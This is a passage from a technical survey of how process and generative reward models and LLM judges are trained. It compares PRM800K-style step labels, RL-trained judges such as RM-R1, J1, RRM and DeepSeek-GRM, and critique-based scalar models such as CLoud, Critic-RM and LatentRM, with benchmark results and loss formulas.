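Labels for steps are harder to obtain than labels for whole solutions. Human annotators supplied about 712,000 step labels for PRM800K, a widely used dataset. The automatic alternative is to sample many continuations from a given step and count how many reach the right answer. The usual rule accepts a step if any continuation succeeds, but a model can recover from a mistake, so this rule accepts some wrong steps. Zhao and colleagues instead divided the success rate after the step by the rate before it and accepted the step if the ratio was at least 0.8. A step that cuts the success rate from 60% to 30% has a ratio of 0.5 and fails, although it could pass under the usual rule. They then had a 32B reasoning model write the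 rationales and discarded any solution where the model's verdict on any step disagreed with the automatic label, which removed about half of the data.

*Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the older filter, which keeps rationales whose final verdict is right, with a stricter one, which keeps only rationales that agree with the human labels at every step. The older filter yielded 128,000 rationales and the stricter one 65,000, but training on the smaller set produced a clearly better verifier for guiding a search for solutions. With the stricter filter, 1,000 rationales covering about 8,000 step labels were enough for a 14B verifier to outscore a scalar verifier trained on all 712,000 labels by up to 8 points on ProcessBench.

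ProcessBench tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step in a solution, or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with wrong final answers and accuracy on solutions with right ones, so a verifier that accepts every solution scores zero.

### What the token, the rationale and the votes each add

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the direct verifier did about as well as the scalar one or slightly better, as their similar formulas would suggest. Adding rationales improved results much more. On college mathematics, GenRM-CoT could beat the scalar verifier with a single rationale. On GSM8K, averaging the scores from just two sampled rationales worked better than using one rationale generated by always taking the most probable token, and averaging over more rationales helped further.

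GenPRM and *StepWiser* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later measured these contributions more cleanly by training verifiers with and without rationales on the same step labels. *StepWiser* trained its judges with reinforcement learning. The table gives average ProcessBench scores.

| Verifier | Verdict only | One rationale | Eight rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM, 7B | 60.0 | 75.2 | 80.5 |
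| StepWiser, 7B | 47.9 | 60.5 | 61.8 |
| StepWiser, 1.5B | 34.3 | 36.2 | – |

The 15-point gain for GenPRM probably overstates how much reasoning at the time of judgment helps. A larger model wrote its training rationales, so the version trained on them received more information than the version trained only on "Yes" and "No". Running the code accounts for little of the gain, since a GenPRM trained on text reasoning alone scored 78.8 with eight votes. StepWiser did not learn its rationales from a larger model. Both of its versions were trained on the same labels and rewarded for correct verdicts, so the 12.6-point gain at 7B is better evidence that the rationale itself helps. At 1.5B the gain was only 1.9 points, which suggests that a rationale helps more the better the underlying model can reason.

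Voting added 5.3 points for GenPRM and 1.3 for StepWiser. Xiong and colleagues suggest that voting can correct little when a verdict has only two options, but GenPRM's verdicts also have two. Reinforcement learning may partly explain StepWiser's smaller gain. In early runs, its judge became so uniform that all four samples for a prompt gave the same verdict, and voting cannot correct an error that every sample shares. Xiong and colleagues also group verifiers that output only a "Yes" or "No" token with scalar models, because neither explains its judgment. The measurements support this grouping, since the token alone changes little.

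### From imitation to practice

Training a model to imitate a fixed set of filtered rationales now looks like the weakest part of the 2024 recipe. When Xiong and colleagues tried this with their 1.5B model, it scored 23.1 on ProcessBench, slightly below the 24.1 of a model fine-tuned to give only a verdict. Reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own rationales and is rewarded when the verdict is right, brought the score to 36.2. Imitation worked for Zhao and colleagues and for Khalifa and colleagues, but they started from models that other developers had already trained to reason.

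StepWiser still needed a label for every step, and sampling the continuations took about two weeks on eight high-end processors. *RL Tango* (2025) avoids such labels by training a solver and a step-by-step verifier together with reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues compared the two approaches on ProcessBench, where the Tango verifier scored 43.9 and the best StepWiser model scored 61.9. They concluded that step labels provide a much richer signal than the correctness of the final answer.

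A newer result makes that conclusion doubtful. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a rationale, a label for each step and a label for the whole solution. The reward was 1 if the label for the whole solution was right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4B Qwen3 model's ProcessBench score from 60.3 to 85.2. In the same comparison, the 32B GenPRM scored 77.6, and GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus, which had no special training as verifiers, scored 79.4 and 79.3. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1-mini scored higher than all of them, at 87.9. Much of the difference from Tango may come from the stronger base model, but step labels are evidently not essential.

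Fan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that helps to explain the result:

information about the steps in the rationale ≥ U − E − S.

Here U is the model's uncertainty, before it reasons, about whether the solution is correct, E is the uncertainty that corresponds to its error rate, and S is the uncertainty that would remain if the true step labels were known. If the model starts with no idea (U = 1 bit), ends up wrong 10% of the time (E = 0.47 bits), and the steps fully determine the outcome (S = 0), its rationale must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about which steps are correct. The bound weakens when the steps determine the outcome only loosely. Fan and colleagues saw smaller gains on AgentProcessBench, which covers AI agents that carry out multi-turn tasks, where the same training improved three Qwen3 models by 2.5 to 5.4 points.

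Khalifa and colleagues found two problems with step verifiers that write a rationale before giving a verdict. The probability of the verdict token tends to be close to 0 or 1, as it is with judges that explain a score before giving it. Their verifier also became more likely to mark steps as wrong once it had marked an earlier one as wrong.

Better error detection also improves solutions only modestly. Xiong and colleagues had a 7B policy write its solutions in chunks, with a judge that could reject each chunk and make the policy try again, up to five times. On two sets of math problems, the policy averaged 57.4% alone, 61.5% with a verdict-only judge and 63.2% with StepWiser. The two judges differed by 22 points on ProcessBench, but the policy's averages with them differed by less than 2 points.

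## Training reward models to reason with reinforcement learning

In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that had learned to reason at length largely because training rewarded it for correct final answers. By May, five research teams had applied the same method to judging. They treated the judge as a policy that reads a prompt and the responses, writes a rationale and a verdict, and earns a reward if the verdict matches an existing label. A preference dataset then works like math problems with an answer key, and nobody has to write or grade a rationale.

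The recipes differ mainly in what the judge learns before reinforcement learning begins. The judge in *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) first learned to imitate rationales from stronger models. DeepSeek-GRM, from *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), did the same on a larger scale. RRM, from *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), learned to judge by reinforcement learning alone, as did the judges in *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025).

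| Judge | Starting model | Judgments imitated first | Examples for reinforcement learning | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1, 32B | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 8,700 | 64,000 | 91.4 |
| RRM, 32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | none | drawn from 420,000 | 91.2 |
| J1, 70B | Llama-3.3-Instruct | none | 22,000 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 27B | Gemma-2 | 186,000 | 237,000 | 86.0 |
| JudgeLRM | Qwen2.5-Instruct | none | 100,000 | 75.2 |

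The last column is a rough guide at best, because the judges differ in size and starting model. Whitehouse and colleagues also used RewardBench to choose which version of J1 to keep, which favors J1 on that benchmark.

### How GRPO trains a judge

All five teams used GRPO. Suppose response A is labeled as better, and the judge writes eight separate judgments of the pair. Six pick A and earn +1, and two pick B and earn −1. The mean reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.866, so GRPO gives each right judgment an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.866 = 0.58 and each wrong one (−1 − 0.5) / 0.866 = −1.73. Training makes right judgments more likely and wrong ones less likely, and here each wrong judgment has three times the weight of each right one. If only two of the eight were right, each of those would get 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. A right judgment gets a larger advantage on a pair that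 the judge usually gets wrong.

Training assigns the same advantage to every token in a judgment, from the first word of the rationale to the verdict. A false sentence in the rationale therefore becomes more probable when the verdict happens to be right. The method relies on this accidental reinforcement averaging out over thousands of pairs, so that the judge keeps the reasoning patterns that tend to lead to right verdicts.

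Two devices keep the changes small. For each token, GRPO computes a ratio, ρ, of the token's current probability to its probability when the judge wrote it. The token contributes the smaller of two quantities to the objective:

ρ × advantage, or (ρ limited to the range 0.8 to 1.2) × advantage.

If a token in a correct judgment had a probability of 0.50, training gains nothing by raising it above 0.60 until the judge writes a new batch. Training also penalizes the judge for moving away from the starting model. The weight of this penalty varies widely between recipes. Chen, Li and colleagues set it to 0.001, while Liu, Wang and colleagues used 0.08 because at lower settings their judge tended to collapse on some kinds of prompt, such as those in the Chat section of RewardBench.

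The judge learns nothing from a group of judgments that all reach the same verdict. On a pair that the judge gets right nine times out of ten, a group of eight is unanimous 43% of the time, and a group of four, the size Liu, Wang and colleagues used, is unanimous 66% of the time. They dropped examples that a smaller model had judged correctly all three times. In *EnGRICH* (2026), when every judgment in a group is wrong, the judge revises one of them with the help of a rubric, and a successful revision replaces the original.

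### Labels for questions without an answer key

Unlike math problems, most chatbot requests don't come with a correct answer, so Whitehouse and colleagues deliberately generated worse responses to train their judge. For each of 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a language model wrote an altered version of the prompt and answered that instead. Its answer served as the rejected response to the original prompt. They added 5,000 pairs from MATH, in which the rejected solution reaches the wrong final answer. This training required no human preference labels, but answering a slightly different question is only one of the many ways a response can be bad.

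RRM's training pool is larger and more varied. It contains 80,000 pairs from the original Skywork dataset, 80,000 from Tülu 3 (an open collection of training data), and 80,000 that GPT-4o labeled. For another 180,000, small reasoning models answered questions with known answers, and a program paired right answers with wrong ones.

A judge rewarded only for its verdict can learn to use any clue to the label, even an accidental one. In one source that made up about 30% of the Skywork dataset, Chen, Li and colleagues found that every rejected response contained a formatting marker that opens a chat turn, and that no chosen response did. A judge could have scored perfectly on those pairs by checking only for the marker, so the researchers removed the whole source.

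### What counts as a right verdict

RM-R1 and RRM give +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, while J1 gives 1 or 0. The two schemes yield identical advantages under GRPO, but Whitehouse and colleagues got different scores when they compared them on an 8B judge. With the negative reward, the judge scored 44.9 instead of 42.0 on JudgeBench, and 42.0 instead of 48.3 on FollowBenchEval, a set of 205 pairs that test detailed instructions. Unless the two runs treated unreadable verdicts differently, most of the gap is probably due to chance, which is a reason to be careful with small differences between recipes.

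J1 also trains on both orders of every pair so that verdicts do not depend on which response comes first. One variant gives the reward only when the judge is right in both orders. This raised the share of PPE Correctness pairs that the 8B judge got right in both orders from 39.1% to 43.9%, and cut the share on which its verdict changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7%. Accuracy in a single order fell slightly, from 59.2% to 58.4%.

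Their pointwise version removes the problem. The judge scores each response alone from 0 to 10, and both judgments earn a reward if the chosen response gets the higher score, so ordinary preference pairs are enough to train it. The pointwise judge was right on 53.8% of the same pairs and tied on 9.4%. Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that it does better than the pairwise judge, but the pairwise judge gets credit only when it is right in both orders, while the pointwise judge has to be right only once. If each tie counts as half right, the pointwise judge scores 58.5%, almost the same as the pairwise judge in a single order.

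DeepSeek-GRM reads all the responses together and writes a score from 1 to 10 for each. It receives a reward of +1 if the best response scores strictly higher than every other, and −1 otherwise. It can also score a single response, in which case the score must equal the label to receive +1. *R3* (2025) criticizes RM-R1 for being unable to score a single response or answer yes or no, and reports higher scores than RM-R1 on most benchmarks.

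JudgeLRM has the most elaborate reward. The judge scores two responses from 1 to 10, and the training data contains GPT-4's scores for the same responses. The judge earns 1 point for correct formatting. It earns 2 for putting the responses in the same order as GPT-4 and loses 1.5 for the wrong order. It earns 1 more for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if its scores differ from GPT-4's by no more than two points in total. If the order is right and the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's, it earns another 0.2. For example, if GPT-4's scores are 8 and 5, a judge that writes 7 and 5 gets 1 + 2 + 0.6 = 3.6, and one that writes 5 and 8 gets 1 − 1.5 = −0.5.

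The extra terms helped on PandaLM, a test set with human labels. Without the last two, the 7B judge's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false identifications, fell from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a bonus for rationales longer than 120 tokens also lowered it, to 71.3. But the result did not carry over to broader tests by Chen, Li and colleagues, in which JudgeLRM averaged 64.3 across RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, compared with 73.9 for their own 7B judge.

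### Rubrics, solutions and principles

A judge can fail by applying the wrong standard as well as by reasoning badly. RM-R1 prompts the judge to classify each request as either chat or reasoning, which includes math, code and anything that takes several steps of inference. For reasoning tasks, the judge solves the problem itself and compares both responses with its own solution. For chat, it writes a rubric for that request, weights each criterion, explains the weights, and then quotes or summarizes the responses as it applies the rubric.

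In one example, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One chatbot lists eleven without explanation, and the other explains seven. A judge trained without imitation wrote a rubric of relevance (40%), comprehensiveness (30%) and clarity (30%), and chose the list of eleven. RM-R1 gave accuracy 40% of the weight and chose the response with explanations, partly because the list included "vision loss", which it judged untypical of the disease. RM-R1's rubric is clearly better suited to a medical question, but its reasoning is weaker, because damage to the retina is a well-known complication of sickle-cell disease.

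DeepSeek-GRM writes its criteria, called principles, before its critiques. Liu, Wang and colleagues first tested the idea on untrained judges. Writing its own principles did not improve GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section (76.1 without them and 75.9 with them), but accuracy rose to 77.8 when the team kept only principles that had led to correct scores. For Gemma-2-27B, the three figures were 59.1, 64.0 and 68.0. The selection used the correct labels, so the last figure for each model is an upper estimate of what good principles can do. These results convinced the team that the judge should learn to write principles during training.

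Results from trained judges are mixed on whether it helps to prescribe how they reason. DeepSeek-GRM averaged 69.9 across RewardBench, both halves of PPE, and RMB, and 67.5 when trained without principles. For RM-R1, asking for rubrics added 0.6 points on RewardBench, and sorting requests by type added another 0.7. Whitehouse and colleagues found no consistent benefit from prompting J1 to plan its evaluation first. With a simpler instruction to think, J1 came to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses without being told to.

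These rewards measure a rubric's quality only through the verdict. Later methods supervise the rubric directly. *Rationale Matters* (2026) uses separate models to test the rubric during training, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) uses criteria from experts to teach the judge.

### Does imitation have to come first?

Chen, Li and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, because a weaker model may never produce a good rubric by itself and so never be rewarded for one. They therefore first trained their judge to imitate written rationales. To build the training set, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge about 8,700 response pairs. Around a quarter of its verdicts were wrong, mostly on harder chat requests. They gave OpenAI's o3 each faulty rationale with the correct answer, and o3 wrote a corrected one. The judge learned to imitate the resulting rationales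 before moving on to reinforcement learning.

Their own measurements support a weaker claim. The table shows RewardBench scores for the 32B judge as they added each part of the recipe.

| Training | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8 | 74.3 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 85.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 92.5 | 81.5 | 89.7 | 94.4 | 89.5 |
| With rubrics | 93.0 | 82.5 | 90.8 | 94.2 | 90.1 |
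| With requests sorted by type | 92.3 | 82.6 | 91.6 | 96.3 | 90.8 |
| With imitation first | 95.3 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 | 91.4 |

Reinforcement learning accounts for 3.7 of the 5.6 points gained, and imitation for 0.6, which is about the sampling error in a single score. Most of the benefit of imitation is in the Chat section, where it restored accuracy the model had before training and then lost. The stronger argument for imitation is that it made training more stable. A 14B judge's reward rose smoothly with imitation but dropped sharply near the end of the run without it.

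The DeepSeek team's experiment gives a similar estimate. Their starting model, which had been trained to follow general instructions but not on any judgments, averaged 66.1. Imitation alone raised this to 68.8, reinforcement learning alone to 68.7, and both together to 69.9. Either step alone gives most of the improvement, and adding the other gains about a point. Their imitation data was also flawed because, for some examples, they told the model writing the judgments which response was best, and it sometimes gave its conclusion without any analysis.

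J1 shows that a good judge can be trained without imitating judgments. EvalPlanner, an earlier judge, was trained on the same 22,000 pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses a fixed collection of better and worse rationales. At 8B parameters, J1 scored 42.0 on JudgeBench to EvalPlanner's 30.2, and 73.4 on RM-Bench to EvalPlanner's 68.1. At 70B, J1's leads were only 3.4 and 0.6 points. Training on newly generated judgments, as J1 does, seems to help a small judge more than a large one.

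RRM learned to judge without example rationales to imitate, as *Reward Reasoning Model* emphasizes, but it started from models that had already learned to reason by imitation. DeepSeek had trained those models on 800,000 examples of reasoning, most of them from R1. After RRM's training, 63% of its rationales contained words associated with self-checking, up from 53%, and it broke problems into parts about half as often.

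Training before reinforcement learning matters most for judging math. RM-R1 also tried starting from DeepSeek's reasoning models and skipping its own imitation stage. At 7B, the resulting judge scored 83.9 on the math section of RM-Bench, compared with 67.0 for the judge built on an ordinary Qwen model. On RMB, which covers everyday requests, it scored 55.1, compared with 66.4 for the Qwen-based judge. At 32B, the two judges' averages over three benchmarks were nearly equal, at 81.5 and 81.2.

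So a developer can skip training a model to imitate judgments and lose about a point, at least with models of 27 billion parameters or more. None of these papers ran the same test on a 7B judge, where the worry about undiscovered rubrics is most plausible.

Imitation alone is also not enough. The RM-R1 judge averaged 79.2 on the three benchmarks after imitation and 81.2 after reinforcement learning. Chen, Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose a shortcut, such as choosing the more confident response, nearly always agrees with the real standard. A set of imitation data that keeps only successful judgments will contain few cases where the two disagree. If the rate is 1 in 10,000, then

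probability that 8,700 examples contain no disagreement = (1 − 0.0001)^8,700 ≈ 0.42,

and a judge that learned the shortcut would fit the data perfectly. In reinforcement learning the judge also produces failures, where disagreements are more common, and loses reward for them.

### Ranking more than two responses

RRM compares exactly two responses at a time, but best-of-N selection requires choosing among many. *Reward Reasoning Model* tests two ways to do this with pairwise comparisons. The first is a knockout tournament, in which RRM judges random pairs of responses and the winners advance. Choosing among 32 responses this way takes 31 comparisons. The second compares every response with every other, which takes 496 comparisons, and converts the wins and losses to Elo ratings. Elo, the rating system used in chess, uses the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale.

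A knockout tournament is almost as accurate as Elo rating and needs fewer comparisons. With eight solutions to each MATH problem, the 32B judge picked a correct one 90.0% of the time by knockout (7 comparisons) and 90.3% by Elo (28 comparisons). Judging each pair eight times and taking the majority added 0.4 points to the knockout result. But a knockout identifies only a winner, and reinforcement learning needs a score for every response, so the RRM team used Elo for that, comparing each of eight responses with four others chosen at random.

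Best-of-32 selection on three of PPE's test sets gave the following accuracy. Each judge chose from the same responses.

| Judge | MATH | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | GPQA (graduate science) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, scalar | 56.3 | 67.0 | 44.0 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 56.9 | 64.8 | 46.3 | 56.0 |
| RRM, 7B | 82.0 | 69.1 | 49.2 | 66.8 |
| RRM, 32B | 89.8 | 81.3 | 61.1 | 77.4 |
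| RRM, 32B, five votes per pair | 91.8 | 83.0 | 64.3 | 79.7 |

These gains are large, particularly in math, perhaps partly because RRM is built on reasoning models, while ordinary chat models of 2024 wrote the responses. A judge that solves problems better than the models it is judging can work out the answer and look for a response that matches. The table does not show how well RRM would choose among responses from a model as strong as itself. The RRM team also trained a judge on the same data to answer without reasoning, and the reasoning version did much better on math and code.

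DeepSeek-GRM scores any number of responses in one judgment, so it needs no tournament. To improve its scores, Liu, Wang and colleagues sample several judgments, each with its own principles, and add up the scores. This voting also produces finer scores than the ten-point scale allows. For example, two responses that both tend to get a 7 might total 226 and 231 after 32 judgments.

A second model, called a meta reward model, is trained to filter the votes. It is an ordinary scalar model that reads a judgment and predicts whether it is right. Only the half of the judgments with the highest predictions count. DeepSeek-GRM's average score rose from 67.9 with one sampled judgment to 71.0 with 32, and to 72.8 with the filter. Keeping only the judgment that the filter rated highest gave 71.5, slightly more than counting all 32. With one judgment, the judge scored 69.9 when it always wrote its most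 probable token. Compared with that score, voting added 1.1 points and the filter added another 1.8.

### Against scalar models

The DeepSeek team made the most direct comparison with single-pass scoring by training a scalar model from the same Gemma-2-27B base as its generative model, using all the compatible data.

| Judge | RewardBench | PPE human preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
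|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 filtered judgments | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The generative judge has the higher average, but the scalar model scores higher on both halves of PPE, including the correctness half, where reasoning should help most. Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest that a scalar model picks up hidden signs of correctness, while a generative judge has to be able to check the answer in writing. The other recipes fit this explanation, since the judges that started from stronger reasoners did better. On the same three PPE test sets as above, but judged in pairs, DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.6 with 32 votes, J1-70B scored 78.2 with 32 votes, and RRM-32B scored 80.7 with one judgment.

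In May 2025, RM-R1 averaged 81.5 on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, the highest score of any judge compared in its paper. The 70B scalar model INF-ORM averaged 78.8. That summer, the 8B scalar model Skywork-V2 beat the best RM-R1 judge by 5.5 points on RewardBench and 8.9 on RM-Bench, but it was trained on 26 million preference pairs, compared with about 72,000 for RM-R1. Reinforcement learning used labels much more efficiently, but it did not produce the most accurate judge on these benchmarks.

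### Generative judges in published model recipes

DeepSeek used its own models as judges before it published DeepSeek-GRM. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 gave feedback on its own answers to open-ended questions, with several votes per judgment. It scored 87.0 on RewardBench with one vote and 89.6 with six. Its score on the Reasoning section improved most, from 84.3 to 89.2.

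The technical summary *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026) explains that, for tasks a program cannot check, DeepSeek-V4's policy also serves as the generative reward model, so no separate scalar model is needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training the model to judge and to answer together, so that improvements in its reasoning carry over to its judgments. DeepSeek says this design produces robust scores with only a small, varied set of human labels.

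Other methods give the judge its criteria instead of having it write them. *DR Tulu* (2025) trains a model to search for sources and write long, cited answers. Each question has a rubric, and a judge model scores each weighted item in it 0, 0.5 or 1. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) observes that medium-sized models often misapply such rubrics, so it trains the judge with reinforcement learning before using it to train other models. Several leading models apply the rubric to each sample response, and their median score on each criterion becomes the label. The judge gets one reward for output that a program can read and another for agreeing with the label on each criterion, but its reasoning text is not scored.

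## Models that write a critique and then compute a scalar score

In a hybrid reward model, writing a critique lets the model reason about the response before scoring it, and the scalar head can give different scores to two responses that would tie if the model had to write the score as text.

A test in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) shows why the computed score matters. The researchers asked Command R+, a large model from Cohere, to score responses from 0 to 10. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, it scored the better response higher in only 7% of pairs, or 37% if it wrote a critique first. Guessing would yield 50%, so most of these failures were probably ties, which counted as errors. A 35B scalar model that read Command R+'s critiques got 81% of the same pairs right, though it had also learned from human preferences. In a closer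 comparison, Lee and colleagues gave a scalar model the same text that a generative model had when it wrote its scores, including the reasoning, and the scalar model fit the training rankings much better.

### Critiques from an outside model

In Ye and colleagues' design, an outside language model, rather than the reward model, writes a short paragraph about how helpful and correct each response is, and the researchers append it to the response. They then train a scalar reward model on 5,000 human-labeled pairs in this form, using a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that requires a wider score gap when the labeler had a stronger preference. The outside model must also critique every response that the reward model scores later.

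The table shows the average of the four RewardBench section scores for three starting models and three of the six critics that Ye and colleagues tried.

| Critic | LLaMA2-7B base | Command 35B base | Command R, 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Command R+ | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

Strong critics helped the two base models considerably, but the weakest critic made the 7B model worse. Command R had already learned from a large amount of preference data, and GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised Command R's score by only 0.9 points, while the other five critics lowered it. All of these reward models performed poorly. After training on 5,000 pairs, nearly all of them scored below 50% on the easy Chat section.

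Ye and colleagues estimate that one preference pair with a good critique is as useful for training as about 40 pairs without critiques. The figure comes from a 35B model that scored higher after training on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques than on 200,000 plain pairs. With Command R+'s critiques, 5,000 pairs were as useful as about 90,000 plain ones, a ratio of 18. Adding Command R+'s critiques to all 200,000 pairs made almost no difference. Critiques seem to have served mainly as a substitute for preference data, which is useful when human labels are scarce.

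### CLoud: a reward model that writes its own critiques

Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, removed the need for an outside critic at the time of judgment. Their model, CLoud, keeps the language model's ordinary output layer and adds a scalar head. It writes a critique of one response and then computes a score. Training has three steps:

1. The model learns to imitate critiques written by a teacher, the much larger Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct.
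2. The model writes its own critiques of the training responses, and these replace the teacher's.
3. Both output layers train together on the new data.

The loss in the third step is

loss = preference loss + λ × critique loss.

The preference loss is the Bradley-Terry loss, computed from scores that depend on the critiques. The critique loss is the usual next-token loss on the critique, which keeps the model from losing its ability to write while it learns to score.

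Ankner and colleagues compared CLoud with scalar reward models trained from the same Llama 3 base models. CLoud's average accuracy on RewardBench was 4.65 percentage points higher at 8B parameters and 5.84 points higher at 70B. Its advantage was smaller when the models chose the best of 16 responses to each request in ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The win rate of CLoud's choices against a fixed opponent was 1.84 points higher at 8B and 0.89 points higher at 70B. Averaging scores over several critiques helped only on reasoning problems, by at most 0.70 points.

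The teacher also decided which response in each training pair was better. The scalar models learned only from these decisions, while CLoud learned from the teacher's explanations as well. Some of CLoud's advantage may therefore come from richer training data rather than from writing a critique before each score.

### Whose critiques to train on

CLoud's second step replaces the critiques of a 405B model with those of a much weaker one. When Ankner and colleagues skipped this step and trained on the 405B model's critiques, accuracy fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. The drop left the 8B model about a point below the plain scalar model. In best-of-16 selection, the models trained on the 405B model's critiques did worse than the scalar models at both sizes.

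The likely cause is that the scalar head learns to rely on better critiques than the model later writes itself. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025), in *TRACT*, measured this mismatch in a closely related judge, which writes a rationale and then computes an expected score from the probabilities of the numbers 1 to 5. They first trained a 7B model on GPT-4's rationales. On its training examples, the model's root-mean-square error was 0.12 points when it read GPT-4's rationales and 0.63 when it read its own.

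They then used this judge to write new rationales for the training data, paired each with the correct score even when the judge had given a different one, and trained the original model again from scratch on these pairs. The new judge's error was 0.45 with either the training rationales or its own. Its scores were less accurate on the training rationales than before, but it had learned to score from rationales like its own.

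This judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.650 with the reference scores on four test sets. The average was 0.623 for a judge trained without rationales and 0.556 for one trained on GPT-4's, so training on a stronger model's reasoning was worse than training on none. But self-written rationales helped only in combination with a loss that penalized numerical error. When Chiang and colleagues used ordinary next-token training and had the judge write its score, the correlation was 0.521 with self-written rationales and 0.557 with GPT-4's.

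### Critic-RM: filtering critiques without a teacher

CLoud still needs a stronger model to teach it to write critiques, and the developer of the strongest model doesn't have one. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, designed Critic-RM to work without such a teacher. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which is also the base for the reward model, writes ten critiques of every training response, each with a score from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a pair only if the chosen response has the higher average score. To improve the remaining critiques, the model either merges them into summaries, which should drop complaints that only one critique made, or rates each critique and keeps the best two. The written scores are used only for filtering, and a scalar head produces the final reward.

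Yu and colleagues also changed how the two losses combine:

loss = λ × critique loss + (1 − λ) × preference loss.

The weight λ stays at 1 for the first pass through the data, so the model learns only to write critiques. During the second pass, λ falls steadily to 0.1. This schedule delays training the scalar head because the head tends to overfit if it sees the same preference pairs more than once, while the model benefits from seeing many varied critiques. Keeping λ constant or training the scalar head first gave worse results.

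For a fair comparison, the earlier designs were retrained using the same preference data and 70B model. The table gives overall RewardBench scores.

| Method | 10% of the data | All data | All data, 32 critiques averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 81.5 | 86.4 | – |
| Outside critiques (Ye and colleagues) | 86.3 | 87.3 | – |
| CLoud | 85.9 | 87.6 | 88.5 |
| Critic-RM, summaries | 87.7 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
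| Critic-RM, best two | 87.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 |

Critic-RM trained on a tenth of the data outscored the scalar model trained on all of it. This agrees with Ye and colleagues' finding that critiques help most when labels are scarce. The Critic-RM abstract reports a relative improvement of 3.7% to 7.3% over other judges, while the lead over the scalar model is 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points. Most of that lead comes from the Safety section, where the scalar model scored 83.8 and both versions of Critic-RM scored above 94. The filter may account for part of the lead, because removing noisy pairs also improved the plain scalar model.

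One of the paper's examples shows how a better critique can improve scoring. A user asks the chatbot to describe a time when it had to make a difficult decision. The chosen response is about a construction manager who extended a deadline. The rejected response is a longer, more polished story about fixing a difficult software bug, which didn't involve much of a decision. CLoud generated a critique praising the rejected story as clear and specific, and scored it 0.66, compared with 0.46 for the chosen one. Critic-RM generated a critique with the correct objection that the rejected story didn't answer the question, and scored it 0.07, compared with 0.97 for the chosen one. However, this critique also included the objection that the rejected story was fictional, which is equally true of the chosen one.

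CLoud's advantage over a scalar model shrank from 5.84 points in its original paper to 1.2 in Yu and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because they started from a stronger model that already followed instructions. When Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek compared judges built on Gemma-2-27B, CLoud averaged 68.7 and the scalar model 68.6. CLoud was 5.5 points better on RMB and 4.3 points worse on PPE Correctness. Averaging over eight critiques added just 0.3 points, because the scores barely changed even when the critiques changed a lot. A scalar head can evidently learn to produce much the same score whatever the critique contains, and CLoud's loss doesn't reward the model for writing critiques that improve the score.

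### LatentRM: rewarding rationales that help the scalar head

LatentRM, which Lee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, makes that the goal of training. Its two parts, a writer and a scorer, start as copies of the same language model. The writer reads a prompt and several responses, sets out criteria, assesses each response, and gives each a score from 0.0 to 10.0. The scorer reads all of this and computes its own number for each response from the hidden state just before the written score.

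These numbers imply a probability for every possible ranking through the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: first the best response from all of them, then the best of those left. If the scorer gives A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, then

P(A, then B, then C) = e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 ≈ 0.49.

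The training data contains the correct ranking but no correct rationale. Lee and colleagues therefore treat the rationale as a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the data leaves out but that helps to explain it. Let x be the prompt and responses, z the rationale, and y the true ranking. The probability that LatentRM gives to the true ranking is an average over all the rationales it might write, with each weighted by how likely the writer is to produce it:

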